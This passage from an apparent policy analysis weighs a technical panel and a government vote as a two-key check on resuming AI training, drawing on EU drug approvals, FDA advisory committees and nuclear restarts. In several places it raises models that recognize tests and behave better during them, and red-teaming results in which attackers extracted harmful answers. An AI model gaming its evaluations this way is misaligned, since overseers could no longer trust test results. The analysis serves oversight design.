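| CHMP delivers its opinion | 210 days | 180 days |
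| Company asks for re-examination | 15 days | 12 days |
| Company submits its grounds | 60 days | 60 days |
| CHMP re-examines the opinion | 60 days | 60 days |
| EMA forwards the final opinion | 15 days | 12 days |
| Commission drafts its decision | 15 days | 12 days |
| Commission decides after the states' vote | 15 days | 12 days |

The compromise text also allows the Commission to return an opinion to the EMA "in duly justified cases", without waiting for a government to raise a new question. If a government does raise one, the Commission may refer the application back to the EMA. The old text required it to do so if it judged the question important and new. After the EMA replies, the drafting and the vote start again. The Commission must still explain any departure from the opinion.

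The CHMP gains its own power to act on weak applications. If it considers within the first 90 days that the data are too poor or immature, it can list the deficiencies and set the company a deadline, and the application lapses if the company misses it. The panel in the example agreement could use a similar power, so that its specialists would not have to choose between a certificate and a formal refusal when a developer has not done enough testing.

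### Lecanemab: experts in favor, governments undecided

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. The Japanese company Eisai developed it with the American company Biogen. The drug slightly slows the decline in memory and daily functioning, but can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Most patients with these side effects have no symptoms, though a few become seriously ill. People who carry two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4 have the highest risk of these side effects.

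In July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusing lecanemab because its small benefit did not outweigh the risk. Eisai asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding patients with two copies of ApoE4. In November 2024 the CHMP issued a favorable opinion for people with one copy or none. In this narrower group, patients on lecanemab got worse by 1.22 points over 18 months on a dementia symptom scale from 0 to 18, compared with 1.75 points for those on a placebo. Brain swelling was also less common than in the full trial population.

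The CHMP changed its answer without a new trial. Limiting the medicine to a narrower group of patients improved the balance of benefit and risk, and the experts then had to judge whether half a point less decline justified the remaining risk, which measurement could not settle. Their opinion was scientific in form, but it already contained a judgment about how much risk to accept for a modest benefit, the kind of judgment that the vote supposedly adds.

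In January 2025 the Commission asked the CHMP whether safety information that had emerged since November required a change in its opinion, and whether the wording of the measures to limit risks was clear enough. The CHMP reaffirmed its opinion in February. In March the member states voted on the Commission's draft authorization and gave "no opinion". The Commission took the draft to the Appeal Committee, which also gave no opinion. The Commission then authorized lecanemab in April.

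The authorization came five months after the favorable opinion, more than twice the 67 days that the ordinary limits allow. The referral back accounted for part of the delay and the appeal for much of the rest. Neither changed who could receive the drug, so eligible patients waited longer for no obvious benefit, except perhaps the check on the new safety information. But the Commission could not have known before asking that the CHMP would find nothing to change.

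The Commission had a draft it could defend because of the experts' opinion, and it was able to adopt that draft because the governments failed to agree. Under double consent, their failure to agree would have kept the drug off the market.

### Translarna: experts against, Commission hesitant

Ataluren, sold as Translarna by the American company PTC Therapeutics, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which muscles waste away from early childhood. It is meant for the minority of patients whose disease comes from a genetic error that makes cells stop building a muscle protein before it is complete. These patients had few other treatments when the EU authorized the drug in 2014.

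The authorization was conditional. Under the EU's 2004 regulation, the Commission can authorize a medicine for a serious disease before the company has complete clinical data, if the benefit of making it available immediately outweighs the risk from the missing data. A conditional authorization lasts one year and can be renewed. The company must complete further studies, and the EMA reviews its progress every year. Once the studies confirm the benefit, the company can receive an ordinary authorization.

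In September 2023, after a further trial failed to confirm that Translarna worked, the CHMP recommended against renewing its authorization. PTC asked for a re-examination, and the CHMP upheld its negative opinion in January 2024. In May the Commission returned the opinion instead of adopting it and asked the CHMP to take fuller account of all the evidence, including data from patients treated outside trials. The CHMP again recommended against renewal in June and upheld that recommendation in October after another re-examination. In March 2025 the Commission accepted the opinion and did not renew the authorization.

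The experts had reached the same conclusion on Translarna four times in just over a year. The Commission never overruled them, but the drug stayed on the market for 18 months after their first negative opinion on the renewal. Each additional step kept patients from getting lecanemab but let them continue to receive Translarna, whose benefit the CHMP thought unproven. The procedure was nearly the same for both drugs, but Translarna already had an authorization, which remained in force during the dispute.

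A resumption rule would have to set this default separately for each step. Suppose that the states in the example agreement raise the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP for one year, renewable if the panel confirms its certificate. If the higher cap stays in force while the states argue about an unfavorable finding, a government that wants to continue training can prolong the argument by asking the panel new questions. If the cap instead falls back to 10²⁴ when the year ends, delaying the renewal is enough to bring back the pause. The reform follows the first approach for medicines with a five-year authorization, which the Commission can grant when there are safety concerns. Once the company has applied for renewal, the authorization remains valid until the Commission decides.

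Some patients may still get a medicine after the EU refuses to renew its authorization, because EU law lets individual states make unauthorized medicines available in limited circumstances. These exceptions are humane, but they also let states bypass the central decision. Generous exemptions could have a similar effect under the MIRI draft.

### How often does the Commission depart from an opinion?

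The Commission's final decisions rarely contradict the CHMP's opinions. One exception was Orphacol, a medicine for two rare liver disorders, which the Commission refused in 2012 although the CHMP had recommended it. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal the following year, and the Commission then authorized the drug. The final decisions on lecanemab and Translarna both matched the CHMP's last opinion on each drug.

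One could read this as evidence that the political stage is a formality, and that the decision follows almost automatically from an opinion that is legally only advisory. The experts assess thousands of pages of data, while the Commission has no comparable scientific staff and must give reasons only when it disagrees with them. After Orphacol, it also had reason to expect a court challenge if those reasons were weak.

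But counting final decisions misses most of the disagreement. When the Commission has doubts, it returns the opinion, and an opinion that comes back unchanged is not counted as a disagreement. Companies also withdraw applications when they expect a negative opinion, so the CHMP objects to more applications than it refuses. The 2004 regulation at least requires a company that withdraws before the opinion to give its reasons, which the EMA publishes. The 2011 regulation requires the Commission to keep a public register of committee proceedings, including draft decisions and voting results, so outsiders can see how often governments failed to agree.

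High agreement is also easier to achieve for medicines than it would be for AI. The CHMP gives opinions throughout the year, using methods that companies, regulators and courts know well, and governments can see how its past opinions turned out. A panel on resuming AI training might issue a single certificate in its first ten years. Governments would then have no track record to judge it by, and they could agree with it much less often.

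### Where the comparison with an AI pause fails

An AI agreement could copy several parts of the EU's procedure, including the deadlines, the written reasons and the limited grounds for a referral back. The decision is harder to copy because when governments disagree about a medicine, the Commission takes over, and it is a permanent executive with its own legal powers. An agreement between the United States, China and ten other states would have no such body. Washington and Beijing, which each hold a veto under the MIRI draft, seem unlikely to let an international official decide whenever they fail to agree.

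The EU voting rule also works very differently from the resumption vote in the example agreement. Suppose the agreement adopted the EU rule and counted each state equally. Nine votes in favor would oblige the executive to raise the cap, and nine against would forbid it. If no state abstained, four to eight votes in favor would count as no opinion, and after an appeal the executive could decide either way. With a favorable certificate, it could raise the cap even if eight governments had voted against it, whereas four can block an increase under the agreement's present rule. Governments have accepted this for drugs, which may harm some of the people who choose to take them, but they seem much less likely to accept it for a technology they think could endanger everyone.

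The EU can also correct a decision after authorizing a medicine. The EMA collects reports of side effects, and the Commission can suspend or revoke an authorization after asking for the EMA's opinion. When action is urgent, a single member state can suspend the use of a medicine on its own territory, but must inform the Commission and the EMA by the next working day. The Commission then opens an EU-wide review, during which it can order provisional measures, and has six months to reach a final decision. Pharmacies can stop selling the drug in the meantime, which protects new patients but doesn't undo the harm to those who have already taken it.

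Lowering a training cap again would not work as well, since states cannot easily recall a model that others have copied. A conditional approval would limit how many dangerous models developers could train, but it would not make any of them recoverable. The agreement could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep new models in secure facilities until the approval became permanent. This would make the EU's conditional approach much more useful for AI, but it would also remove much of the commercial benefit governments hoped to gain by resuming training.

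The power of one state to act alone in an emergency transfers more easily. In the example agreement, any government could be allowed to halt a training run on its territory and trigger an immediate review by the panel, while raising the cap would still require nine votes. Most governments could probably stop such a run under domestic law anyway. The duty to notify the others within a day is more useful, because a flaw found in one country's laboratories may also exist elsewhere.

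The two processes also differ in the evidence available. The CHMP could draw on a trial that compared lecanemab with a placebo in about 1,800 people before anyone sold the drug in Europe. The panel could not run such a trial on a model that nobody has trained. The closest equivalent would be a series of small increases, with a certificate after each one. Each step would supply evidence about the next, but this would require many more votes.

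## When does a second approval prevent mistakes, and when does it only add delay?

A second approval makes it harder to resume training whether or not the conditions are met, so it prevents some premature resumptions but also delays some justified ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often each body errs, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether the two bodies tend to err in the same cases.

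*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses a simple economic model to compare three ways of choosing projects when reviewers make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of one reviewer after another. In a polyarchy, any reviewer can accept it alone. In a committee, the reviewers vote, and the designer decides how many votes it takes to accept. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a single reviewer would, but it also rejects more good ones. A polyarchy does the reverse. The two-key design is a hierarchy with two levels.

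### If the two bodies err independently

Suppose that the panel in the example agreement certifies in 10 percent of the cases in which the conditions are not met, and refuses in 10 percent of the cases in which they are. The states, when they vote, make each kind of error 20 percent of the time. All the error rates and costs in this example are invented, because no such panel exists. The example also treats the vote as a second judgment of the same question, so it counts a government as mistaken if it accepts the certificate but votes no because it dislikes how the benefits would be shared, even though that objection is not about whether the conditions are met.

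If the errors are independent, training resumes falsely only when both bodies are wrong, which happens in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent of cases where the conditions are not met. When the conditions are met, both bodies must be right for training to resume, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of cases, so the risk of wrongful delay is 28 percent. With the panel alone, both risks would be 10 percent. If either body could lift the cap by itself, the risk of false resumption would be 28 percent and the risk of wrongful delay 2 percent.

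Suppose the conditions for resuming training are met in 500 of 1,000 decisions. The panel certifies 450 of those 500 cases, but also 50 of the 500 in which the conditions are not met. The states' vote then prevents 40 of the 50 false resumptions but wrongly delays 90 of the 450 justified ones. The vote is therefore worth having only if a false resumption does more than 90/40 = 2.25 times as much harm as a wrongful delay.

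For other odds, let p be the probability that the conditions are met, a the panel's error rate, b the states' error rate, F the cost of a false resumption and D the cost of a wrongful delay. The vote pays if

F / D > [p / (1 − p)] × [b(1 − a)] / [a(1 − b)]

With the error rates above, the last fraction is 2.25. If the conditions are 80 percent likely to be met, the break-even ratio rises to 9. If they are 20 percent likely to be met, it falls to about 0.56, and the vote is worthwhile even if a wrongful delay is a somewhat worse mistake than a wrongful resumption. A vote is therefore most useful early in a pause, when a certificate would be surprising, and least useful after years of successful safety research.

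People's estimates of F/D vary much more than this. Someone who thinks a false resumption could kill everyone may put the ratio in the thousands, and would want the vote almost regardless of how likely it was to prevent a mistake. Someone who expects to catch a dangerous model before its release, and thinks a year without better medical research is a great loss, might put it at two.

The break-even ratio of 2.25 is also too low if voting takes time. If a wrongful delay lasts a year, until the next vote, and even a favorable vote takes three months, the 360 cases in which both bodies rightly approve add another 90 years of delay. The break-even ratio then doubles to 4.5. The EU's dispute over lecanemab caused this kind of delay, since the extra steps took months and left the same patients eligible.

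Repeated applications strengthen the case for a vote. If the conditions remain unmet for five years and the states apply for a certificate every year, a panel acting alone has a 41 percent chance of certifying wrongly at least once. Adding the vote reduces the risk of a false resumption over the five years to about 10 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent from year to year, which is roughly right if the panel runs new tests and wrong if it reuses the old ones.

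Instead of adding a vote, the states could require more of the panel's specialists to agree, which Sah and Stiglitz call raising the level of consensus in a committee. If each of the fifteen specialists independently errs 35 percent of the time, a majority of eight errs about 11 percent of the time in either direction. Requiring nine votes instead of eight cuts wrongful certificates to about 4 percent and raises wrongful refusals to about 25 percent. The stricter rule achieves most of what the vote does, without a second procedure. But specialists who read the same file do not err independently, and neither do two bodies that rely on the same tests.

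### If they make the same mistakes

The probability that both bodies err at once is

j = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where r is the correlation between their errors. At r = 0 the errors are independent, and j is the 2 percent from before. At r = 0.5, j is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 8 percent, which is the new risk of false resumption. The risk of wrongful delay is the probability that at least one body errs, a + b − j, or 22 percent. In the 1,000 decisions, the vote now prevents only 10 false resumptions and causes 60 wrongful delays, so the break-even ratio rises to 6. The inequality still holds if (b − j)/(a − j) replaces its last fraction.

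The correlation cannot exceed two-thirds in this example because the states err more often than the panel. At two-thirds, the states repeat every mistake the panel makes and add some of their own. The vote then prevents no false resumptions, however harmful those would be. A vote that simply copies the panel does less harm because it only adds delay.

| Arrangement, at even odds | False resumption | Wrongful delay | Vote pays if F/D exceeds |
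|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 10% | 10% | Does not apply |
| Panel and vote, independent errors | 2% | 28% | 2.25 |
| Panel and vote, correlation 0.5 | 8% | 22% | 6 |
| Panel and vote, correlation two-thirds | 10% | 20% | No ratio is high enough |
| Vote copies the panel | 10% | 10% | Vote changes nothing |

The most obvious reason two approvals make the same mistake is that they rely on the same evidence. If a model recognizes tests and behaves better during them, the technical panel receives a reassuring report and passes it on to governments that have no other report to check it against. Engineers call a fault that disables several safeguards together a common-mode error. In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to guards at nuclear plants and warned that adding more of them after the attacks of September 11, 2001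 could make the plants less secure.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's comparison with aircraft. Each additional engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing weighed these effects and gave the 777 two engines, although many other long-range aircraft had three or more.

Governments could lower the correlation by bringing evidence of their own. An intelligence service may know about a hidden data center that the inspectors have missed, which would cast doubt on whether they can locate the chips in all twelve states. A national laboratory could have its own testers repeat the attempts to get help from the AI with a biological attack. On alignment, a government would probably have the same published research as the panel and less ability to judge it.

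### Why governments follow experts they cannot check

A government may not gather its own evidence even when it could. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but a superior who knows little about the alternatives accepts it for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without the formal right to decide.

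A certificate can make the vote that follows it pointless as a check. If the conditions for resuming training were initially as likely to be met as not, a certificate from a panel that errs 10 percent of the time makes it 90 percent likely that they are met. If the governments' own assessment, which errs 20 percent of the time, finds that they are not met, the probability is still 69 percent. A government that considers wrongly resuming and wrongly refusing equally bad should therefore vote yes despite its own doubts.

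Suppose the states study the file in one case out of five and otherwise approve whatever the panel certifies. Over 1,000 decisions, the vote would prevent 8 false resumptions and cause 18 wrongful delays, compared with 40 and 90 if the states studied every file. Leaving aside the time the vote takes, it would still break even when a false resumption is 2.25 times as harmful as a wrongful delay. Deference alone reduces the vote's benefits and harms in the same proportion, whereas shared blind spots mean the vote prevents fewer false resumptions for each wrongful delay it causes.

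Aghion and Tirole expect subordinates to gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded, when a decision is urgent and when several superiors share control. All three conditions could apply to a resumption vote. Foreign ministries have other business, a state outside the agreement may be catching up, and each of the twelve governments can hope that another will do the careful checking. But any four states can block an increase, so a few governments that checked carefully could affect the outcome. They would probably be the ones with their own frontier laboratories and the most to gain from resuming.

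### When each body relies on the other

Adding a second body may also change the error rates. Sagan points out that people, unlike machines, know when they have a backup, and they may work less carefully because they expect somebody else to catch what they miss. He calls this social shirking. If carelessness raised the panel's error rate to 25 percent and the states' to 40 percent, the risk of false resumption would be 0.25 × 0.4 = 10 percent even with independent errors, which is no better than a careful panel working alone. The risk of wrongful delay would be 55 percent.

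Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that reviewers shirked before the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. This is a guess, and the fault may simply have been hard to see.

Sagan has a better documented example in the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster joint. The joint had two seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. By Sagan's account, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer at first supported postponing the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The backup made them more willing to launch, even though the cold had weakened both seals. Others blame pressure to launch on schedule, or NASA's rules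 for what counted as acceptable risk. A panel member with doubts about a certificate could similarly approve it because the governments still have to vote.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that nobody has public data on how strong these effects are, and that small changes in the assumptions alter the result. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards are useless. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness to 85 percent of what it was, the force never becomes completely useless. Even Sagan's harsher numbers support having two guards. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards at 60 percent each stop 84 percent of attacks, compared with 75 percent for one guard and 83 percent for three. Neither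 model includes false alarms, which for an AI pause would be wrongful delays.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security force to test Sagan's argument. Common-mode errors made the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode errors worse. Bolder behavior left the system more exposed to the next common-mode error but did not cause failure by itself. The model was built mostly on Sagan's own hypotheses, so the results show that his argument is consistent but give little evidence of how large the effects are in practice.

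Bunn proposed measuring them in exercises where mock attackers try to break into real plants. A similar test could work for a certificate, with an outside team occasionally submitting a model with a planted flaw and recording whether the panel and the governments' advisers find it. Enough of these trials would give rough values for a, b and r. The reviewers must not know which files are tests, or they would be unusually careful with them.

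### Why a panel may shade its report

The technical panel may not report what it really believes if it cares about the outcome and can guess how governments will respond.

Suppose the specialists are 90 percent sure the conditions are met and think 80 percent is enough to resume, but know the governments want 95. The governments would vote no if the specialists reported 90, so the specialists are tempted to write 97. If the governments are impatient and would resume at 60 percent, specialists who are 70 percent sure are tempted to write 50. Governments that suspect this will discount the reports, and then the specialists can't persuade them even by honestly reporting 97.

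The problem remains even with a yes-or-no certificate, because the panel can still be more or less strict about doubtful cases. Specialists who expect governments to approve whatever they certify would take most of the blame for a disaster, while a mistaken refusal would be hard to prove. They may therefore act as if they needed nine votes instead of eight, which in the earlier example lowers wrongful certificates to 4 percent and raises wrongful refusals to 25 percent. If the states then check the certificate and err independently 20 percent of the time, the risk of false resumption falls below 1 percent, but the risk of wrongful delay reaches 40 percent. Specialists who expect a strict vote may instead let doubtful cases through, and those who expect governments to ignore them have little reason to work hard. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates put more effort into gathering information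 when their superiors cannot overrule them.

In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from a superior's holds back information for fear of what the superior would do with it. If their aims are close, the superior's right to decide may encourage openness. Specialists appointed to the panel who share the governments' outlook will therefore probably tell them more, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes as the governments.

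Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify, from soft information, which it can't. The logs of a failed attack on an AI model are hard information, while a specialist's sense that a safety method will work on stronger models is soft. Requiring the panel to hand over its logs would make exaggeration riskier, but it would not prevent selective reporting, because in Aghion and Tirole's model even someone with hard evidence chooses which parts to reveal. To detect this, the states would need a list of every test the panel ran, including those it left out of its argument.

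### How often do two reviewers of the same file disagree?

No data exist on AI panels, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long asked advisory committees of outside experts to vote on medicines that its own staff also review. The FDA does not have to follow their recommendations. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation in 22 percent of them, or roughly 83. The FDA was more restrictive than the committee in three-quarters of these disagreements.

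According to RAPS, 271 of the meetings concerned new products, 78 new uses for existing products and 27 safety measures such as warnings. The FDA disagreed with its advisers more often over safety measures, and was less inclined than they were to impose them. It was also more likely to disagree with a divided committee than a united one. Zhang and colleagues found no association between disagreement and either media coverage or the advisers' conflicts of interest.

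Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the FDA followed its committees in 262 of 298 votes (88 percent) on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Most disagreements over new drugs were approvals after a negative vote, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was usually the stricter party. The difference is mostly due to timing. A year after the vote, the FDA had not yet approved 22 of the 149 new drugs that committees favored and had approved 8 of the 66 they opposed. It was therefore the stricter party in 22 of 30 disagreements, almost the same share as in Zhang and colleagues' study.

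By November 2022, however, the FDA had approved 97 percent of the drugs that committees had favored and a third of those they had opposed. Many of the later approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had new evidence. For approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Committees voted twice on eight drugs. Six of these failed the first vote and passed the second, and the FDA then approved all eight. So a refusal is often a delay, and the simple model exaggerates its finality because it allows only one decision.

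High agreement does not prove that two reviewers are accurate. In the invented example with a correlation of 0.5, the panel and the states agree 86 percent of the time, which happens to match how often the FDA and its advisory committees agreed on new drugs after one year. Two independent reviewers who each err in about 7.6 percent of cases would also agree 86 percent of the time. Only the independent pair would make a good two-key design, but the agreement rate is the same for both pairs. Daval and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the FDA's agreement with its advisers. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may arrange the meetings to favor the answer it wants.

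Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, come closer to isolating shared mistakes. They split the votes at 88 committee meetings between permanent members and temporary members the FDA had added for their expertise. Both groups judged the same file on the same day. The majority of temporary members disagreed with the FDA's later action in 11 meetings, and the majority of permanent members did in 17. If these disagreements had been independent, both majorities would have disagreed with the FDA in about two meetings. They did so in five, a correlation of about 0.25. The numbers are small, and the FDA's action is only a stand-in for the right answer. Still, in 18 meetings one group matched the FDA and the other did not, which is more than one might expect from people who had sat through the same presentations.

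The FDA has also been consulting its advisory committees less often. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites the investment bank Jefferies, which counted seven meetings in 2025. The FDA went against the committee after three of them, compared with 16 percent of the time from 2020 to 2024, but seven cases are too few to establish a trend. Jefferies also reported that in September 2025 the FDA decided to phase out committees for individual drug applications because they took too long, and the official then in charge of its drug center had called their reviews redundant. An agency that can choose when to seek advice can avoid an awkward disagreement by not asking. The states in the example agreement could not do this, because the cap cannot rise without a certificate.

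## What can a technical panel certify, and what is left for the vote?

A two-key design works best if the panel and the governments answer different questions, because governments that merely repeat the panel's judgment add little protection. States considering whether to raise a training cap face three kinds of question.

- The test question: did a model, a method or a government pass a stated test? Example: fifty paid testers spent 60 hours each trying to get a model to help with a biological attack, and none succeeded.
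- The risk question: how much danger remains? Example: how likely is it that somebody will cause a catastrophe within five years with a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP?
- The acceptability question: is that danger worth running? Example: should twelve governments accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical research?

The argument for giving the panel only the test question and the risk question is that their answers do not depend on what anyone wants. Whether the testers broke the safeguard is a matter of fact, and so, at least in principle, is the size of a danger. The acceptability question does depend on what people want. A government that expects new industries may reasonably accept a risk that its neighbor, which expects only unemployment, refuses. Knowing how neural networks work does not qualify a specialist to decide which of them is right, and voters cannot remove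 a specialist who decides it for them.

### Questions that science can pose but not answer

In his 1972 article *Science and Trans-Science*, the American physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact which "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science".

One of his examples concerns radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate by half a percent. That mattered because the limit for people near nuclear plants was then 170 millirems a year. But researchers would need about eight billion mice to confirm such a small increase directly at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

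Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can list the chains of failures that would lead to one and combine the known failure rates of the parts to estimate about one accident in ten million years of operation. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody can prove that the engineers have thought of every way a reactor could fail. Checking the estimate by experience would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

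In both examples the answer exists but is impractical to find. Weinberg also includes, among the questions science cannot answer, those about subjects that vary too much to predict, such as how Khrushchev would behave in the Cuban missile crisis, and those that look technical but depend on values, such as which field of research deserves more money. A decision to resume training involves all three kinds. Nobody can train thousands of models at 10²⁵ FLOP and count how many escape control, or predict whether a particular terrorist group will try to use one. Whether theft of a model matters more than unemployment is a question of values, even if both appear in the same technical file.

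A letter replying to Weinberg, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. During a pause, if an experiment could show whether today's control methods work on stronger models, the panel should name it, and the states can wait for the result. Waiting for an answer science can never give would turn the pause into a permanent ban without a vote.

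Weinberg thought the scientist's crucial role in such debates was to make clear where science ends. He admitted that this takes honesty that is hard for people with a position to defend. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side was willing to say that the question could not be resolved. He recommended politics or formal hearings for questions that science leaves open. In those hearings, opposing experts face cross-examination before a board that decides.

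He also described how the dispute over the radiation limit lost most of its importance once engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the limit or less. Smaller increases in the training cap could shrink the problem in a similar way. Raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would require the specialists to extrapolate over a factor of two instead of ten.

### One risk estimate or a list of solved problems

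Finke compares two tasks that states could give a council of AI safety experts. They could ask it for an overall estimate, such as the likelihood of human extinction over the next 25 years with the agreement and without it. The agreement would then stay in force for as long as it substantially lowered that likelihood. (Finke's text has the agreement end in that case, which is apparently a slip.)

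An overall estimate can include dangers that nobody thought to list. But suppose the experts put the likelihood of extinction at 6 percent without the agreement and 4 percent with it. Deciding whether those two percentage points are a substantial difference again means deciding what risk is acceptable, and the states would have handed that decision to the council without noticing. The estimate is also trans-scientific, because nobody can test a 25-year forecast of something that has never happened. If the states ask about "catastrophic harm" instead of extinction, the experts must also decide how much unemployment counts as a catastrophe, and governments may disagree with their answer.

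The alternative is to ask the council whether somebody has solved specific problems that the states consider central. Finke's model is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Finke discusses several possible conditions for AI without recommending any of them.

| Possible condition | What meeting it would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
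| Provable guarantees | A mathematical proof rules out certain harmful outputs or limits how often they occur | Many developers consider this out of reach |
| Timed attack by paid testers | Testers could not get past the safeguards in a fixed number of hours | Users spend far more hours with a released model |
| Complete explanation of outputs | Researchers can trace a model's answers to concepts they understand | Researchers have not agreed on a precise test |
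| No serious incidents during the pause | Existing models do little harm in use | This is weak evidence about stronger models, and opponents of resumption could stage an incident |

Specific problems are easier to check, and governments keep control over which ones go on the list. But a model could meet every condition and still be dangerous in a way the list does not cover. Finke notes that easily verified conditions are generally less accurate indicators of danger, and that none of them would be sufficient by itself.

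The example agreement uses a list, which seems better for a certificate because governments can dispute a finding about a named test by pointing to the evidence. The specialists can still report their overall level of worry, as long as the cap doesn't depend on it.

### Judgments hidden in the tests

Even a simple test involves a choice about acceptable risk. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours in total attacking an AI system. Many got some harmful answers, but nobody got harmful answers to all ten test requests.

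Suppose attackers achieve such a complete success at random, once every 1,000 hours on average. The chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours is e⁻³, or about 5 percent, so a clean test of that length, meaning one with no successes, rules out at 95 percent confidence only rates above about one in 1,000 hours. In general, a clean test of n hours rules out rates above about 3/n per hour. If hostile users spend a million hours a year on the released model, a clean test of 3,000 hours is compatible with up to about 1,000 successful attacks a year, and one of 30,000 hours with up to about 100. Whoever sets the length of the test is therefore also choosing how many successful attacks to tolerate.

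This calculation assumes that the testers are as skilled as real attackers. When the developers opened the same system to the public as a challenge, several people got harmful answers to all ten requests within five days.

Weinberg made a similar point about engineering, where he thought ends and means were "hardly separable". Soviet engineers long built pressurized water reactors without the containment shells that American engineers considered necessary. They thought the accident a shell is meant to contain was not credible, and doubted that the shell would work if the accident were severe enough. The disagreement was partly technical and partly about how safe a reactor should be.

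One remedy is for the panel to work out what each version of a test would rule out and for the states to choose among them. In the example agreement, the states would set the number of hours in condition 3 after seeing the figures above. This removes most of the hidden choice, but the panel still has to decide who counts as a skilled tester and what counts as help with an attack.

A deeper objection is that, for AI, the panel may have no agreed method for answering even the test question. On condition 2, two specialists could accept the same three-year record but disagree about whether the control methods worked, if one suspects that the models behaved well only because they recognized the tests. According to Finke, how best to determine when safety research and society's preparations have gone far enough is an open problem. Eight votes out of fifteen would be enough for a finding, but the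 vote would not make the members' opinions more reliable. The panel should therefore be able to report that a condition is met, that it is not met, or that no accepted method exists for deciding.

### Japan's conformity reviews

Japan has had to decide how to resume a dangerous technology after a national halt. Dawn's *Japan prepares to restart world’s biggest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima* reports that 54 reactors shut down after the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, says in *Japan's nuclear power restart debates* that the disaster led Japan to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. A new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) began work in September 2012, issued its requirements in July 2013 and set out to review every plant against them.

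At Fukushima, the earthquake and tsunami disabled several safeguards at once. The regulator's summary, *実用発電用原子炉に係る新規制基準の要点* (原子力規制委員会, 2014), lists this among the lessons behind the new requirements, which also cover volcanoes, tornadoes and forest fires. The anti-nuclear group CNIC reported that operators also had to assess which combinations of failures could damage the reactor core, partly by calculating probabilities. The review therefore dealt with part of the risk question as well as the test question. But the NRA did not assess evacuation plans, which local governments had to prepare, even though it had widened the emergency zone around each plant from 8–10 kilometers to 30.

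On July 16, 2014, the NRA published its first favorable draft finding, for two reactors at Sendai in southern Japan. Its chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, told reporters that the assessment "does not guarantee safety" and showed only that the plant met the new standards. He added that a restart depended solely on consensus among local residents, municipalities and others concerned.

The same day, a reporter asked Yoshihide Suga, the government's chief spokesman, about criticism that the government was shifting responsibility onto the NRA. Suga replied that the government left safety to the NRA's expert judgment, and that by law the operator would decide whether to restart a reactor that met the standards (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2014). He contrasted this with a government making "arbitrary decisions" about restarts, but he also promised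 that the government would "bear responsibility for safety".

Two months later, the trade minister, Yuko Obuchi, spoke of restarting power stations "certified as safe", Lincoln Daily News reported, although Tanaka had expressly declined to certify their safety. The trade press also went further than Tanaka had, and World Nuclear News' *Safety approval for first Japanese reactor restarts* said that the NRA considered the reactors "safe for operation".

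Tanaka had good reasons for his caution. According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, he said he kept repeating that nuclear power is not absolutely safe because he wanted to avoid the "safety myth", the complacency about accidents that prevailed before Fukushima. But he also said Japan's standards were internationally recognized as the strictest in the world, so people understandably heard more reassurance than he intended.

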